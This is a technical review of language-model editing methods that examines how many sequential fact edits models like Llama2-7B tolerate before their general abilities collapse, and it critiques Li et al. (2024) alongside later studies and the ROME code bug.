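# How many edits a language model can take before it loses general abilities: Li et al. (2024) and later tests

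## How facts are edited into a language model, and how Li et al. tested the damage

Model editing changes a trained language model's answer about one specific fact without training the model again. It usually alters a small share of the model's weights, the numbers set during training that store what the model has learned. People edit models because models pick up errors from their training text and because facts change after training ends. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model trained in 2019, which may still give Theresa May a higher probability than Boris Johnson when asked who the British prime minister is.

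Retraining a language model would correct its factual errors, but it is expensive. *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) estimates that training LLaMA cost over $2.4 million, for 21 days on 2,048 high-end graphics processors. Fine-tuning, a short extra round of training, costs far less, but Mitchell and colleagues point out that fine-tuning on a single corrected example tends to overfit. The model learns that one sentence but handles rewordings of it poorly and changes its answers to unrelated questions. Model editors are meant to correct a fact quickly and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

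In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether editing facts into a model leaves the rest of its behavior unchanged. They wrote new facts into models one after another and tracked the models' general abilities, meaning performance on tasks unrelated to the edited facts, such as exam questions and arithmetic. They concluded that most editing methods are safe for only a few dozen edits. How far that number can be trusted depends a good deal on which editors they used, how they applied them and how they scored the results.

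### What an edit is

Researchers in this field write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). An edit keeps the subject and relation but replaces the object, giving (Space Needle, located in, Paris). This example comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). The new fact is deliberately false, because a model might have already partly learned a true correction before the edit. If the model starts placing the Space Needle in Paris, the change must have come from the edit.

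Each edit works in only one direction, so a prompt that gives the city and asks for its landmark needs a second edit. A triple also does not capture a procedure or a piece of mathematics.

### How the editors work

Li and colleagues list seven methods. Four of them, ROME, MEMIT, PMET and KN, belong to a family called locate-then-edit: the method picks out the part of the network that seems to store a fact, then computes a weight change there. (AlphaEdit, a later editor, is of this kind too.)

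ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, came from an attempt to find where language models store facts. A transformer, the standard design for language models, is a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward module, which works on each word position separately. Meng and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL a factual prompt, added noise to the subject's name so that the model lost the answer, and then restored internal states to see which ones brought the answer back. The states that mattered were in the middle layers, at the last piece of the subject's name. At the peak, restoring feed-forward states there raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 6.6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for attention states.

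ROME treats one weight matrix in one feed-forward module as a key-value memory. The input, or key, is a vector that represents the subject, and the output, or value, is a vector that carries what the model has stored about that subject. To make an edit, ROME first computes the key for "Space Needle", averaged over short random contexts. It then searches for a value that makes the model complete the prompt with "Paris", with a penalty for changing the model's predictions about what kind of thing the Space Needle is. Finally, it adds a correction to the matrix so that the key returns exactly the new value while other keys return nearly what they did before. ROME has no direct access to those other keys, so it estimates their typical pattern from Wikipedia text.

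A rank-one correction is the product of two vectors. It can be arbitrarily large and can change every number in the matrix. Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge and wrote that they did not intend it for large-scale use.

The scalable version is MEMIT, from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*. It spreads each change over several neighbouring layers (six of them in the model GPT-J) and can write thousands of facts in one go. In each layer it looks for the weight matrix $W$ that solves

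$$\min_{W}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert Wk_i-m_i\rVert^2+\sum_{i=n+1}^{n+u}\lVert Wk_i-m_i\rVert^2\right)$$

where the $k_i$ are keys and the $m_i$ the values they should return. The first sum covers the $n$ associations the layer already holds and the second covers the $u$ new ones. ROME insists that the new key return its value exactly. MEMIT accepts a small error on the new facts in exchange for a smaller error on the old ones. It works upward through the layers and recomputes the keys after each, since a change low in the stack alters what every higher layer receives. MEMIT remains a reference point: *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) still uses it to represent the whole family.

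*PMET* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023; a different Li from Li et al., 2024) refines MEMIT. MEMIT changes only feed-forward weights, but its target vector combines the outputs of the attention and feed-forward modules with what the layers below passed along. PMET searches for an attention target and a feed-forward target together, then discards the attention target and writes only the feed-forward target into the weights.

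KN is older and cruder. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) scored feed-forward neurons by how much each contributed to a correct answer, and found about four per fact. To change a fact, they took the weights attached to those neurons, subtracted the vector for the old answer and added eight times the vector for the new one. They tried this on BERT, a small model that fills in blanks, and the new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases. They called the method a proof of concept, but it has since been compared with other methods on models with seven billion parameters (weights).

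MEND, the method of Mitchell and colleagues, edits a model without first locating where the fact is stored. It computes the gradient, the direction in which ordinary fine-tuning would adjust the weights for one correction, and small helper networks turn that gradient into the final weight change. These networks are trained beforehand on sample edits to produce changes that make the model give the new answer to reworded questions without altering its predictions on unrelated inputs.

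The remaining two methods keep their edits outside the original weights. GRACE, from Hartvigsen and colleagues, attaches a codebook to one layer. Each entry holds the internal activation that a faulty input produced, a replacement value and a radius. If a new input produces an activation within the radius of a stored one, GRACE substitutes the stored value for the layer's output. Otherwise the model runs as before. In theory, GRACE can hurt general abilities only when an unrelated question produces an activation within a stored radius. SERAC, from *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (2022), works outside the model. It stores a list of edits and uses a classifier to check whether a question falls under one of them. If it does, a second model answers instead of the original.

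Li and colleagues found that 100 edits to the seven-billion-parameter Llama2-7B took about 16 minutes with ROME, 40 with MEMIT and two with MEND or GRACE. They estimate that 10,000 MEMIT edits would take roughly 120 hours on a single graphics processor.

### One at a time, or in batches

Sequential editing applies edits one after another to the same model, so that each starts from the weights the last one left. In the notation of Li and colleagues,

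$$M_t = E(M_{t-1}, S_t)$$

where $M_0$ is the untouched model, $E$ the editing operation and $S_t$ the set of facts written at step $t$. No fact appears in two sets.

The size of $S_t$ is a separate choice. It can hold one fact, so that each fact gets its own weight change, or many, which is called batch editing. MEMIT, PMET and MEND allow batch editing, while ROME and GRACE take one fact at a time. (Li and colleagues class MEND as a one-at-a-time method, but Meng and colleagues, in the MEMIT paper, describe it as editing several facts at once.) A report of "2,000 edits" can therefore mean 20 weight changes, if the facts were written in batches of 100, or 2,000 weight changes, if they were written one at a time.

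Li and colleagues mainly used sequential editing, changing one fact per step. This is a harsh test for MEMIT, whose inventors wrote 10,000 facts into GPT-J in a single batch. Their figure is therefore not directly comparable to a count of 10,000 successive edits.

### What the usual tests miss

Papers on editing normally report three scores. Edit success measures whether the edited model gives the new fact, for example by assigning "Paris" a higher probability than "Seattle". The paraphrase score measures the same thing with the question reworded. Locality measures whether answers about unrelated facts stay the same, for example whether the model still places other Seattle landmarks in Seattle.

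All three concern short factual completions, so a model can pass them even as it loses the ability to write coherently. Meng and colleagues saw this when they fine-tuned GPT-J on 10,000 false facts for comparison with MEMIT. Edit success was 99.4% and the paraphrase score was 77.0%, but these scores compare the probabilities of two words and do not show whether the model would write either one. Their measure of variety in the generated text fell from 622 to 294, which they described as complete generation failure.

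The locality score can also miss damage. Damage tends to spread first to close neighbours of the edited subject, but ZsRE, one of the two standard collections of test facts, checks a randomly chosen unrelated fact. In the ROME paper, plain fine-tuning of GPT-2 XL barely changed the ZsRE locality score, from 24.2% to 23.2%. Fine-tuning cut the score from 78.1% to 40.4% on COUNTERFACT, which the same paper introduced with neighbouring subjects in mind.

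The usual test procedure also hides accumulated damage. An experimenter makes one edit, measures the three scores, and restores the original weights before editing the next fact. Even when edits do accumulate, the edit success score may not show that the model is about to fail. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), ROME's edit success stays at 100% until the model abruptly forgets.

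Edit success may also be an unreliable measure of editing itself. Many tests feed the model the correct answer word by word and check its prediction of each next word. *CrispEdit* (2026) notes that this reveals both the content and the length of the answer, which inflates the editing method's score.

Testing general abilities directly avoids most of these problems, and newer papers do so extensively. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026), for example, tracks performance on five language-understanding tasks over up to 30,000 sequential edits.

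### How Li and colleagues set up the study

Li et al. edited GPT2-XL, Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and six Pythia models ranging from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. For Llama2 and Mistral, they edited both the base model and a version trained further to follow instructions. GPT2-XL dates from 2019 and the others from 2023, and all were small by the standards of 2026.

With these models, Li et al. asked how general abilities change with the number of edits, whether instruction-tuned models react differently from base models, whether model size matters, whether some abilities decline more than others, and whether editing makes a model less safe. They typically measured after 1, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 edits, and for some methods also after 500 and 1,000.

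Li et al. did not test every editor on every model. MEND and GRACE were unavailable for Mistral-7B, and the Pythia comparison covers only ROME and MEMIT. The paper lists SERAC among its methods but gives no ability scores for it. The settings for each editor came from EasyEdit, a public toolkit, so they were not tuned for long runs of edits.

Li et al. name both ZsRE and COUNTERFACT as sources of edits, but the ability scores for Llama2, Mistral and Pythia come from COUNTERFACT, whose 21,919 records are all deliberately false statements. The captions for Llama2 and Mistral specify a fixed random seed "for a fair comparison". This makes the comparison between methods fair because they all edit the same facts. But if one fact happens to do unusual harm, it affects every later score in that run, and a single run cannot distinguish that harm from the usual effect of editing.

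The study names seven benchmarks. The chance level is the score that guessing earns.

| Benchmark | What it asks | Worked examples in the prompt | Questions | Scored on | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions with four options | 5 | 14,079 | Generated text | 25% |
| BBH | Hard reasoning tasks | 3 | 6,511 | Generated text | About 25%, varies by task |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic word problems | 8 | 1,319 | Generated text | Near 0 |
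| CommonsenseQA | Everyday reasoning, five options | 7 | 1,221 | Generated text | 20% |
| TriviaQA | Reading comprehension | 0 | 17,900 | Generated text | Near 0 |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 0 | 817 | Probabilities of fixed answers | Under 25%, varies by question |
| ToxiGen | Whether a statement is hateful | 0 | 940 | Probabilities of fixed answers | 50% |

The results include no scores for TriviaQA or SERAC. The evidence on general abilities therefore comes from the first four rows, and the evidence on safety comes from the last two.

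For the first five benchmarks, the model has to write its answer, and a program then looks for that answer in the text. A model that produces an empty string or gibberish scores 0, even on MMLU, where random guessing would score 25%. A score of 0 therefore shows that the model no longer produces a readable answer, but not how much knowledge it retains. Even before editing, GPT2-XL scores 3.8% on BBH, far below what guessing would earn, presumably because it seldom writes an answer in the expected form.

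TruthfulQA and ToxiGen instead use the probabilities the model assigns to a fixed set of answers. The test software counts the most likely answer as the model's choice, so even a badly damaged model always has an answer recorded. After a collapse, meaning a fall in general abilities to chance level or to unusable output, the edited models repeatedly score either 0.4333 or 0.5667 on ToxiGen. These scores add up to 1, as one would expect if each model gives a single label to all 940 statements and the correct labels split 43 to 57. For example, after 50 KN edits, Llama2-7B scores 0 on MMLU but 57% on ToxiGen, up from 43% before editing.

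## What Li et al. found, and how well their tables support it

Li and colleagues conclude that the editing methods available in 2024 preserve a model's general abilities for only "a few dozen edits". One of their editors fits that description well. These are the MMLU scores they report for Llama2-7B, which scored 0.459 (45.9% of questions right) before editing:

| Editor | MMLU score after editing |
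|---|---|
| KN | 0 at 10 edits |
| ROME | 0.442 at 20 edits, 0.270 at 50, 0.001 at 100 |
| MEMIT | 0.443 at 100 edits, 0 at 500 |
| PMET | About 0.457 at 1,000 edits |
| MEND | About 0.457 at 1,000 edits |

With ROME, the model's score falls by less than two points over 20 edits, but by 50 edits it is close to 0.25, the score expected from guessing. "A few dozen" is a poor estimate of the limit for the other four editors. KN destroys the model within 10 edits. With MEMIT, the score falls by 1.6 points over 100 edits, then collapses somewhere between 100 and 500. PMET and MEND do almost no damage in 1,000 edits.

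Changing the model can matter as much as changing the editor. PMET barely affects Llama2-7B over 1,000 edits, but it reduces Mistral-7B, a model of the same size and similar design, to a score of 0 within 20 edits. "A few dozen" is therefore a rough middle of outcomes that range from under 10 edits to over 1,000, and it can't be used to predict the limit for a particular editor and model.

Later tests of MEMIT show a similar spread. In *Beyond Memorization*, a 2025 test of medical knowledge editing, LLaMA models' scores on TriviaQA and GSM8K fell to 0 within 100 sequential MEMIT edits. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) used MEMIT to make 3,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model's average over five general benchmarks fell from 58.5% to 47.9%, a real loss but far from collapse.

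### What a collapsed model does

The score of 0.001 after 100 ROME edits is about 14 correct answers in all of MMLU, so the edited model has mostly stopped giving readable answers. Li and colleagues made as many as 10,000 edits in some runs and describe the end state as a "muting effect", in which the model answers everything with empty or meaningless text.

Other researchers have seen the same thing. The LLaMA models in *Beyond Memorization* produced random punctuation. *ManiEdit* (2026) made up to 500 edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using passages of text instead of triples. After 100 edits with either AnyEdit or RECT, two of the editors it compared, the model scored nearly zero on three language tasks. Each of those tasks has only two possible answers, so guessing would have scored far above zero.

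Li and colleagues interpret the muting effect as damage to the model's "intrinsic knowledge structure". They may be right, but a score of 0 shows only that the answers are unreadable.

The same problem affects their claim that editing lowers all abilities to a roughly similar extent. They include reading comprehension in that claim but report no scores for it, and the other tests all require written answers. To solve the paper's example GSM8K problem, the model has to work out a program's downloads for two months from the first month's figure and then add up all three, whereas an MMLU question needs only a single letter. A muted model fails both, so the scores fall to zero together whichever abilities the edits damaged first.

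Only models that can still answer questions can show whether editing affects abilities separately. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, at cautious settings. The model's score on MMLU, a set of exam questions, was 0.6275 both before and after the edits. Anand then asked the model about facts that had not been edited, supplying three retrieved documents each time: one correct, one out of date and one written to mislead. Accuracy on these questions fell from 0.592 before the edits to 0.471 after. The test covers only one model and one editing method, but it shows that editing can damage one ability without lowering the score on another.

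### Do instruction-tuned models hold out longer?

Li and colleagues report that instruction-tuned models lose general abilities more slowly than base models. ROME and MEMIT, each applied to Llama2 and Mistral, give four comparisons at 100 edits, with mixed results.

Two of the comparisons support the claim: Llama2 edited with MEMIT and Mistral edited with ROME. The first gives only modest support on MMLU, because the base model lost just 1.6 points and the chat model had little room to do better. For Llama2 edited with ROME, the chat model's scores are nearly the same as the base model's, so they are little evidence for or against the claim.

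Mistral edited with MEMIT is a counterexample to the claim, since the base model scores 0.246 on MMLU and the instruction-tuned model scores 0. It is a weaker counterexample than it looks, because neither edited model is usable. The base model still picks an option but is right no more often than chance, and the instruction-tuned model gives no readable answer.

Two comparisons therefore support the claim and one goes against it, each from a single run. Later experiments don't repeat the comparison between a base model and its own instruction-tuned version, but they show how much tuned models differ from each other. Anand used MEMIT to write 1,000 facts, in batches of 100, into two instruction-tuned models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from 0.6275 to 0.6050 on MMLU, while Mistral-7B-Instruct ended at 0.2425, which is chance level. Anand calls the pattern of which pairings survive "idiosyncratic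 rather than principled".

Yang and colleagues got a similar result with 3,000 MEMIT edits drawn from ZsRE. The scores are averages over their five benchmarks:

| Model | Type | Before editing | After 3,000 MEMIT edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 58.5 | 47.9 |
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 57.3 | 25.7 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Base | 44.8 | 18.1 |

The tuned LLaMA model lost 55% of its score and the base Mistral model 60%, while the tuned Qwen model lost 18%. The gap between the two tuned models suggests that instruction tuning doesn't give strong protection, and model family seems to matter more here. Even Qwen's apparent resistance depends on the editing method, since AnyEdit and RECT ruined the same Qwen model within 100 edits in *ManiEdit*.

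Training a model to reason at length doesn't seem to help much either. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, edited DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which was trained this way. Ten ROME edits lowered its average accuracy on reasoning benchmarks by 2.74 points, and after 100 edits accuracy was close to zero. The base Llama2-7B declined in much the same way under ROME in 2024.

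An instruction-tuned model may still keep its general abilities through more edits than its base version under some editors. The 2024 tables are weak evidence for this, though, so a developer shouldn't assume that chat training raises the number of safe edits.

### Do larger models hold out longer?

The evidence on model size is weaker still. Li and colleagues concluded from the six Pythia models that larger models lose less, especially under ROME. But after ten ROME edits, the mid-sized models, with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, keep their scores far better than the two largest, with 6.9 billion and 12 billion.

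MMLU scores can't support the claim, because every Pythia model starts near chance level. A model at that level has almost no exam knowledge to lose, so its score can change much only if it stops producing readable answers.

Li and colleagues describe MEMIT as relatively insensitive to model size, but the rows for the 2.8-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models in their MEMIT results are identical. Two models of such different sizes are very unlikely to match on every score, so at least one of the rows is probably wrong. Without that row, the comparison has a gap in the middle of its range of model sizes.

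A year later, Yang and colleagues tested a much wider range of sizes. They used their own fine-tuning method to write 1,000 facts into each of four Qwen2.5 models, with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. General ability stayed within about four points of the unedited score at every size. The smallest model's score rose from 58.5 to 59.3, so it showed no damage that a larger model could have avoided. The experiment shows that a good editing method can work on large models, but it provides very little evidence about whether size protects a model from a bad one.

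Two competing editing methods in the same paper, RLEdit and UltraEdit, did worse on 14-billion-parameter models than on smaller ones. Larger models also weren't better at learning the new facts. With the fine-tuning method, success on reworded questions fell from 83.4% at 7 billion parameters to below 70% at 72 billion. *Propagation and Pitfalls* (2024) also found that larger models were no better at learning an edited fact or reasoning from it, although it measured the effects of the edits, not performance on general benchmarks.

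The best hint that larger models tolerate more edits comes from their internal states. Ren and colleagues identified the ten main directions along which one layer's internal states vary, then measured how closely those directions matched the originals after editing, where 1 means no change and 0 means no resemblance. After 20 ROME edits the match was 0.274 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 and 0.621 in the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2. After 100 edits it was below 0.01 in both. So the larger model may have tolerated a few dozen more edits. But the models also differ in generation and training, and either could explain the gap.

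### Safety scores

Li et al. write that even dozens of edits noticeably compromise the safety of language models, including those with safety training. Their evidence comes from TruthfulQA and ToxiGen.

Most scores move by only a few points in the first few dozen edits. Each test has fewer than 1,000 questions, so a single score has a margin of error of about three points, and many of these shifts could be noise. The direction of a larger shift is also hard to interpret. The recurring ToxiGen scores of 0.4333 and 0.5667 suggest that a collapsed model gives every statement the same label, which can make it appear safer or more dangerous depending on the label.

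Li et al. warn that safety scores can improve misleadingly at very high edit counts because of the muting effect, but the same caution should apply when a score falls. Llama2-7B also scored only 43% on ToxiGen before any editing, which is worse than chance, so there was little safety for the test to detect in that model.

Several of the safety rows for PMET also repeat the rows for ROME. Llama2-7B's MMLU score collapses within 100 ROME edits but stays almost intact after 1,000 PMET edits. It would be strange for the two editors to have identical effects on safety, so the repeated rows shouldn't count as separate evidence.

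The larger gap is that neither test measures refusal, although much of safety training consists of teaching a model to refuse harmful requests. A model could start giving out instructions for making a weapon with no change in its TruthfulQA score, and a lower score wouldn't mean that it refuses less. The 2024 results therefore don't show whether editing weakens refusal, which is what most people have in mind when they call a model safe.

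### Results that need a second run

The paper's text is inconsistent about MEND, but the scores are clear enough. Llama2-7B scored about 0.457 on MMLU after 1,000 edits with MEND, and Li and colleagues call the method comparatively stable on their project page. Ren and colleagues, however, saw it collapse under sequential editing.

GRACE is the stranger case. Li and colleagues report that it collapses as well, which is surprising for a method that leaves the original weights alone. Three later tests point the other way:

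- In *UniEdit* (2025), GRACE's editing scores stayed nearly unchanged even after a large number of edits.
- *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that GRACE preserves unrelated knowledge but struggles to update facts.
- Ren and colleagues measured a locality score of 15.5 on their reasoning model before editing and exactly 15.5 after a full sequence of GRACE edits.

None of these is a rerun of the 2024 benchmarks, so they don't directly refute the collapse, but they make it hard to believe that GRACE generally causes one. In the test by Ren and colleagues, GRACE got 38% of the edited questions right in their original wording but only 3% when they were reworded, the same as the unedited model. If GRACE rarely applies an edit to a reworded version of the same question, it should hardly ever apply one to an unrelated exam question. A setting that made each stored edit match far too many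 inputs could cause the collapse, but then the setting would be at fault.

Software bugs may have affected other results. In November 2024, the month after the paper came out, the maintainers of EasyEdit, the toolkit that supplied the editor settings, announced that they had fixed computational bugs related to ROME and MEMIT. We can't tell from the published scores whether those bugs affected them, but the comparison of model sizes relies entirely on ROME and MEMIT, and the comparison on instruction tuning relies mostly on them.

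Li et al. used a single random seed, so their results may depend on the order of the edits. Anand applied the same 1,000 edits in different orders and measured how much each run damaged the model's judgment about which documents to trust. The damage was nearly the same in two orders for MEMIT on Qwen (0.102 and 0.107), but it varied more than threefold across three orders for LoRA on Mistral (0.090, 0.149 and 0.047). A gap as wide as the one Li et al. found between KN and PMET on Llama2-7B would probably remain if the edits were reordered. The smaller differences between base and instruction-tuned models might not, and Li et al. ran each of those comparisons only once.

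## Why some edits break a model at once: the collapse of ROME and its repair

In early 2024, months before Li and colleagues published, several researchers found that most ROME edits are nearly harmless but a few ruin the model. This makes a limit of "a few dozen edits" much less useful than it would be if every edit did a little damage that added up, because the outcome depends on which facts someone edits.

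### The warnings of January 2024

Li et al. present their evaluation as a first, but they cite two papers from January 2024 that had already measured the general abilities of edited models. Li et al. add comparisons of instruction-tuned models and model sizes, but their central finding, that repeated editing erodes general abilities, does not go beyond those papers.

One of the two is *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024). They applied KN, MEND, ROME and MEMIT to GPT-2 XL and to the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-1 and LLaMA-2, then tested the models on eight tasks ranging from arithmetic to summarization. A single KN edit cut LLaMA-1's scores to nearly zero on all eight. The damage from ROME was slower, and scores fluctuated as they fell.

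Gu and colleagues attribute the damage to excessive weight change. After one ROME edit to GPT-2 XL, 10% of the entries in the update were larger than 17.1% of the original weight. After 15 edits, 52.2% were. They interpret this as overfitting to the edited facts. The measurement shows only that the weights drift. Their remedy, RECT, provides better evidence because it reduces the drift, which lets them test whether the model then does better.

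RECT ranks the entries of an update by the relative change each would make to its weight, keeps the top 40% and sets the rest to zero. The edited models kept over 94% of their editing performance and more of their general abilities on most tasks, though sentiment analysis remained a problem. Gu and colleagues left open whether RECT would work for larger numbers of edits, but the near-zero scores in *ManiEdit* after 100 RECT edits suggest that it often won't. RECT is also poorly suited to a single enormous update, because multiplying every entry by 100 leaves the ranking unchanged and RECT would keep the top 40% at full size.

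The other January paper, *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, found that such updates exist. Its experiments used ROME to edit GPT-J with four random sets of 1,000 COUNTERFACT facts, one fact at a time. At first the model slowly lost earlier edits and got worse at language tasks. Then a single edit made it lose nearly everything, including the ability to take new edits. This collapse came as early as 100 edits in one set and as late as 1,000 in another.

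The researchers then took each fact at which a model had broken and edited it into a fresh model, which also broke. These edits, called disabling edits, moved the weights about 400 times as far as normal edits did. ROME's sudden collapse therefore depended little on the number of earlier edits, although its slow decline did depend on that number.

### One fact is enough

In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested how common disabling edits are by editing COUNTERFACT facts into fresh copies of three models, one fact per copy. Running a full set of benchmarks after each edit would have taken far too long, so they used perplexity as a quick warning sign. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. A perplexity of 50 means the uncertainty about the next word is about the same as in a choice among 50 equally likely words. They counted anything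 above 1,000 as a collapse.

A single ROME edit was enough to collapse GPT-2-XL for 77 facts, GPT-J for 85 and Llama2-7B for 21. The worst edit raised GPT-J's perplexity from 50 to 184,391. No ROME edit from ZsRE collapsed GPT-J, so a study that draws its edits only from ZsRE could miss the problem.

The usual locality score can also miss a collapse. After one edit changed the maker of a product called Motion from Apple to Microsoft, GPT-2-XL got a perfect locality score of 1, but its perplexity was 6,275. Its score on PIQA, a two-option test of physical common sense, fell from 71% to 55%. Another edit, which changed Vanderbilt University's location to Toronto, got a locality score of 0 but did not make the model collapse.

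For the two GPT models, nearly all the facts that cause collapse when edited in have a one-word subject at the very start of the prompt, such as "Minecraft" or "Canada". Yang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write 1,392 false facts in this style, and 469 of them (about one in three) collapsed GPT-2-XL, compared with about one in 285 in COUNTERFACT.

These rates fit the scattered break points in *Model Editing at Scale*. Editing any one of 85 facts among COUNTERFACT's 21,919 disables GPT-J, so a random sequence of edits should hit one of them after about 260 edits on average, with wide variation.

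### The clash over ROME and MEND

Yang and colleagues combined the disabling facts from all three models into a list of 107 "hard" facts. They edited these one after another into a single model, then did the same with 107 ordinary facts in a fresh copy. These are the results for Llama2-7B, with accuracy on four of MMLU's 57 subjects:

| Editor | MMLU subset, ordinary facts | Perplexity, ordinary facts | MMLU subset, hard facts | Perplexity, hard facts |
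|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.369 | 37 | 0.369 | 37 |
| ROME | 0.368 | 37.5 | 0.254 | 119 billion |
| MEMIT | 0.283 | 100 | 0.247 | 68,500 |
| MEND | 0.256 | 44,600 | 0.230 | 40,700 |

Editing ordinary facts with ROME did almost no harm, but editing them with MEND destroyed the model. Li et al. found the reverse with the same model and collection of facts. In their tests, ROME ruined the model within 100 edits, while MEND left it intact after 1,000.

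The difference in how the two studies scored MMLU can't explain the gap. Yang and colleagues also ran SQuAD2.0, a reading test on which the model has to write its answers. The model's score fell only from 0.204 to 0.189 after the ordinary ROME edits, so it could still produce answers.

The choice of facts is a more promising explanation for ROME. Yang and colleagues excluded the hard facts from their ordinary sample, while a random draw from COUNTERFACT could include one. But only 21 facts can each disable Llama2-7B on their own, so 100 random edits have about a 9% chance of including one. Li et al. used a single seed and may have been unlucky, but that isn't the most likely explanation. It also doesn't explain MEND, which failed on both hard and ordinary facts.

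The remaining possible explanation is the software. Both studies used the EasyEdit toolkit, but Li et al. don't state which version they ran. A later guide to EasyEdit describes a setting that restores the original weights after every edit. If this setting was on by mistake, a model "after 1,000 edits" would carry only the last one, which would explain MEND's flat scores. This is a guess that the scores can't confirm.

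Neither of the established differences, the exclusion of hard facts and the scoring method, explains the reversal. The evidence on MEND mostly goes against Li et al. In *Model Editing at Scale*, GPT-J forgot earlier MEND edits almost instantly, and Ren and colleagues later saw MEND collapse too. The results on ROME are split, and I wouldn't treat either 100-edit score as typical.

### The mistake in ROME's code

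In *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024) found a reason in ROME's code, but none in its mathematics, for some updates to be so large.

Let $\bar{k}$ be the subject's key, averaged over prompts with random text in front, and $v_*$ the value that the weight matrix $W$ should return for it. The update $\Delta$ has to supply whatever is missing, so it must satisfy $\Delta\bar{k} = v_* - W\bar{k}$. Among all the updates that do this, ROME wants the one that disturbs other keys least. If $K$ holds those other keys as columns and $C = KK^\top$, that means minimizing $\lVert\Delta K\rVert^2$, and the solution is

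$$\Delta = (v_* - W\bar{k})\,\frac{(C^{-1}\bar{k})^\top}{(C^{-1}\bar{k})^\top \bar{k}}$$

The denominator is a single number that scales the update. Multiplying $\Delta$ by $\bar{k}$ cancels the fraction and leaves exactly the missing amount. The denominator is always positive because the same key appears on both sides of it.

The released code computes something slightly different. In two places it uses $k_o$, the key from the bare prompt with nothing in front:

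$$\Delta_{\text{code}} = (v_* - Wk_o)\,\frac{(C^{-1}\bar{k})^\top}{(C^{-1}\bar{k})^\top k_o}$$

The two keys are usually similar, which causes few problems. If they point in very different directions, the denominator can come close to zero, which makes the update enormous.

A made-up example in two dimensions shows the effect. Suppose $C$ is the identity matrix, $W$ is a single row of zeros, the averaged key is $(1, 0)$ and the value to store is 1. The intended update is $(1, 0)$. If the bare key is $(0.01, 1)$, the denominator in the code is 0.01, so the update becomes $(100, 0)$. The bare prompt still returns the right value, since $100 \times 0.01 = 1$. But the output for an unrelated key of $(0.5, 0.5)$ shifts by 50, whereas the intended update would shift it by 0.5.

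This also explains why the edit success score does not reveal the collapse. The test normally uses the bare prompt, and the faulty formula still returns exactly the requested value for that prompt while ruining the output for nearly everything else.

### Why the first word matters

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, found the same fault independently and measured it. In GPT-J, the denominator averaged 0.04 for facts that caused collapse and 12.78 for normal ones. In Llama2-7B, the averages were 0.01 and 2.63. The rest of the formula differed far less between the two groups.

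They also worked out why one-word subjects can cause collapse in the GPT models. These models read from left to right, so the first word of a prompt can't draw on any other word, and its internal representation differs a lot from those of later words. When "Minecraft" opens the prompt, the bare key comes from that first position. When random text precedes it, "Minecraft" is no longer first, so the averaged key is very different.

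Llama2, Mistral and Llama 3 avoid this because their software adds a start marker before the prompt, which takes the first position. When Yang and colleagues removed the marker, all three models collapsed on the same facts that collapse the GPT models when edited. Llama2-7B also has 21 collapse cases of its own, in which the subject ends in a period, as in "Call Cobbs, Jr." The researchers don't explain why the period matters, but using consistent keys prevents collapse in these cases too.

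### What the repair fixes

The corrected version, r-ROME, uses the averaged key everywhere. Gupta and colleagues tested it with 5,000 sequential edits to GPT-J, scoring the edits themselves as follows:

| Score after 5,000 edits | Original ROME | r-ROME |
|---|---|---|
| Edit success | 62.4 | 97.9 |
| Success on reworded prompts | 59.1 | 96.2 |
| Locality | 52.1 | 59.5 |
| Overall (harmonic mean) | 57.5 | 80.2 |

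The original ROME's scores are close to those of random guessing between two answers. With r-ROME, the model also avoided the sudden loss of performance on four language tasks.

Locality held up less well. It was 80.6 when Gupta and colleagues made each r-ROME edit to a fresh model, and 21 points lower after 5,000 accumulated edits. They claim in their abstract that collapse no longer occurs, and their results support that for the two GPT models they tested. But they admit in their limitations section that performance still degrades at scale and call this an inherent limitation of ROME.

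The same correction, which Yang and colleagues call C-ROME, also fails to store some of the facts that used to cause collapse. With it, the worst of GPT-J's collapse cases raised perplexity only from 49 to 52, but edit success on those cases was just 31%, and in GPT-2-XL it was 5%. These edits fail because the model stores the new value under the averaged key, while a user's plain prompt produces the bare key. Adding random text before the test prompt raised success to 100% in both models, but real users don't start their questions with random text. The correction is still worth using, because this type of fact is rare and a failed edit does far less harm than a ruined model.

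### Did the mistake cause the "few dozen" figure?

Li et al. probably ran the faulty version of ROME. They name only ROME, and in spring 2024 EasyEdit's guide, *An Easy-to-use Knowledge Editing Framework for Large Language Models*, listed ROME and r-ROME as separate methods. This is an inference from the method names, since the version they ran is unknown.

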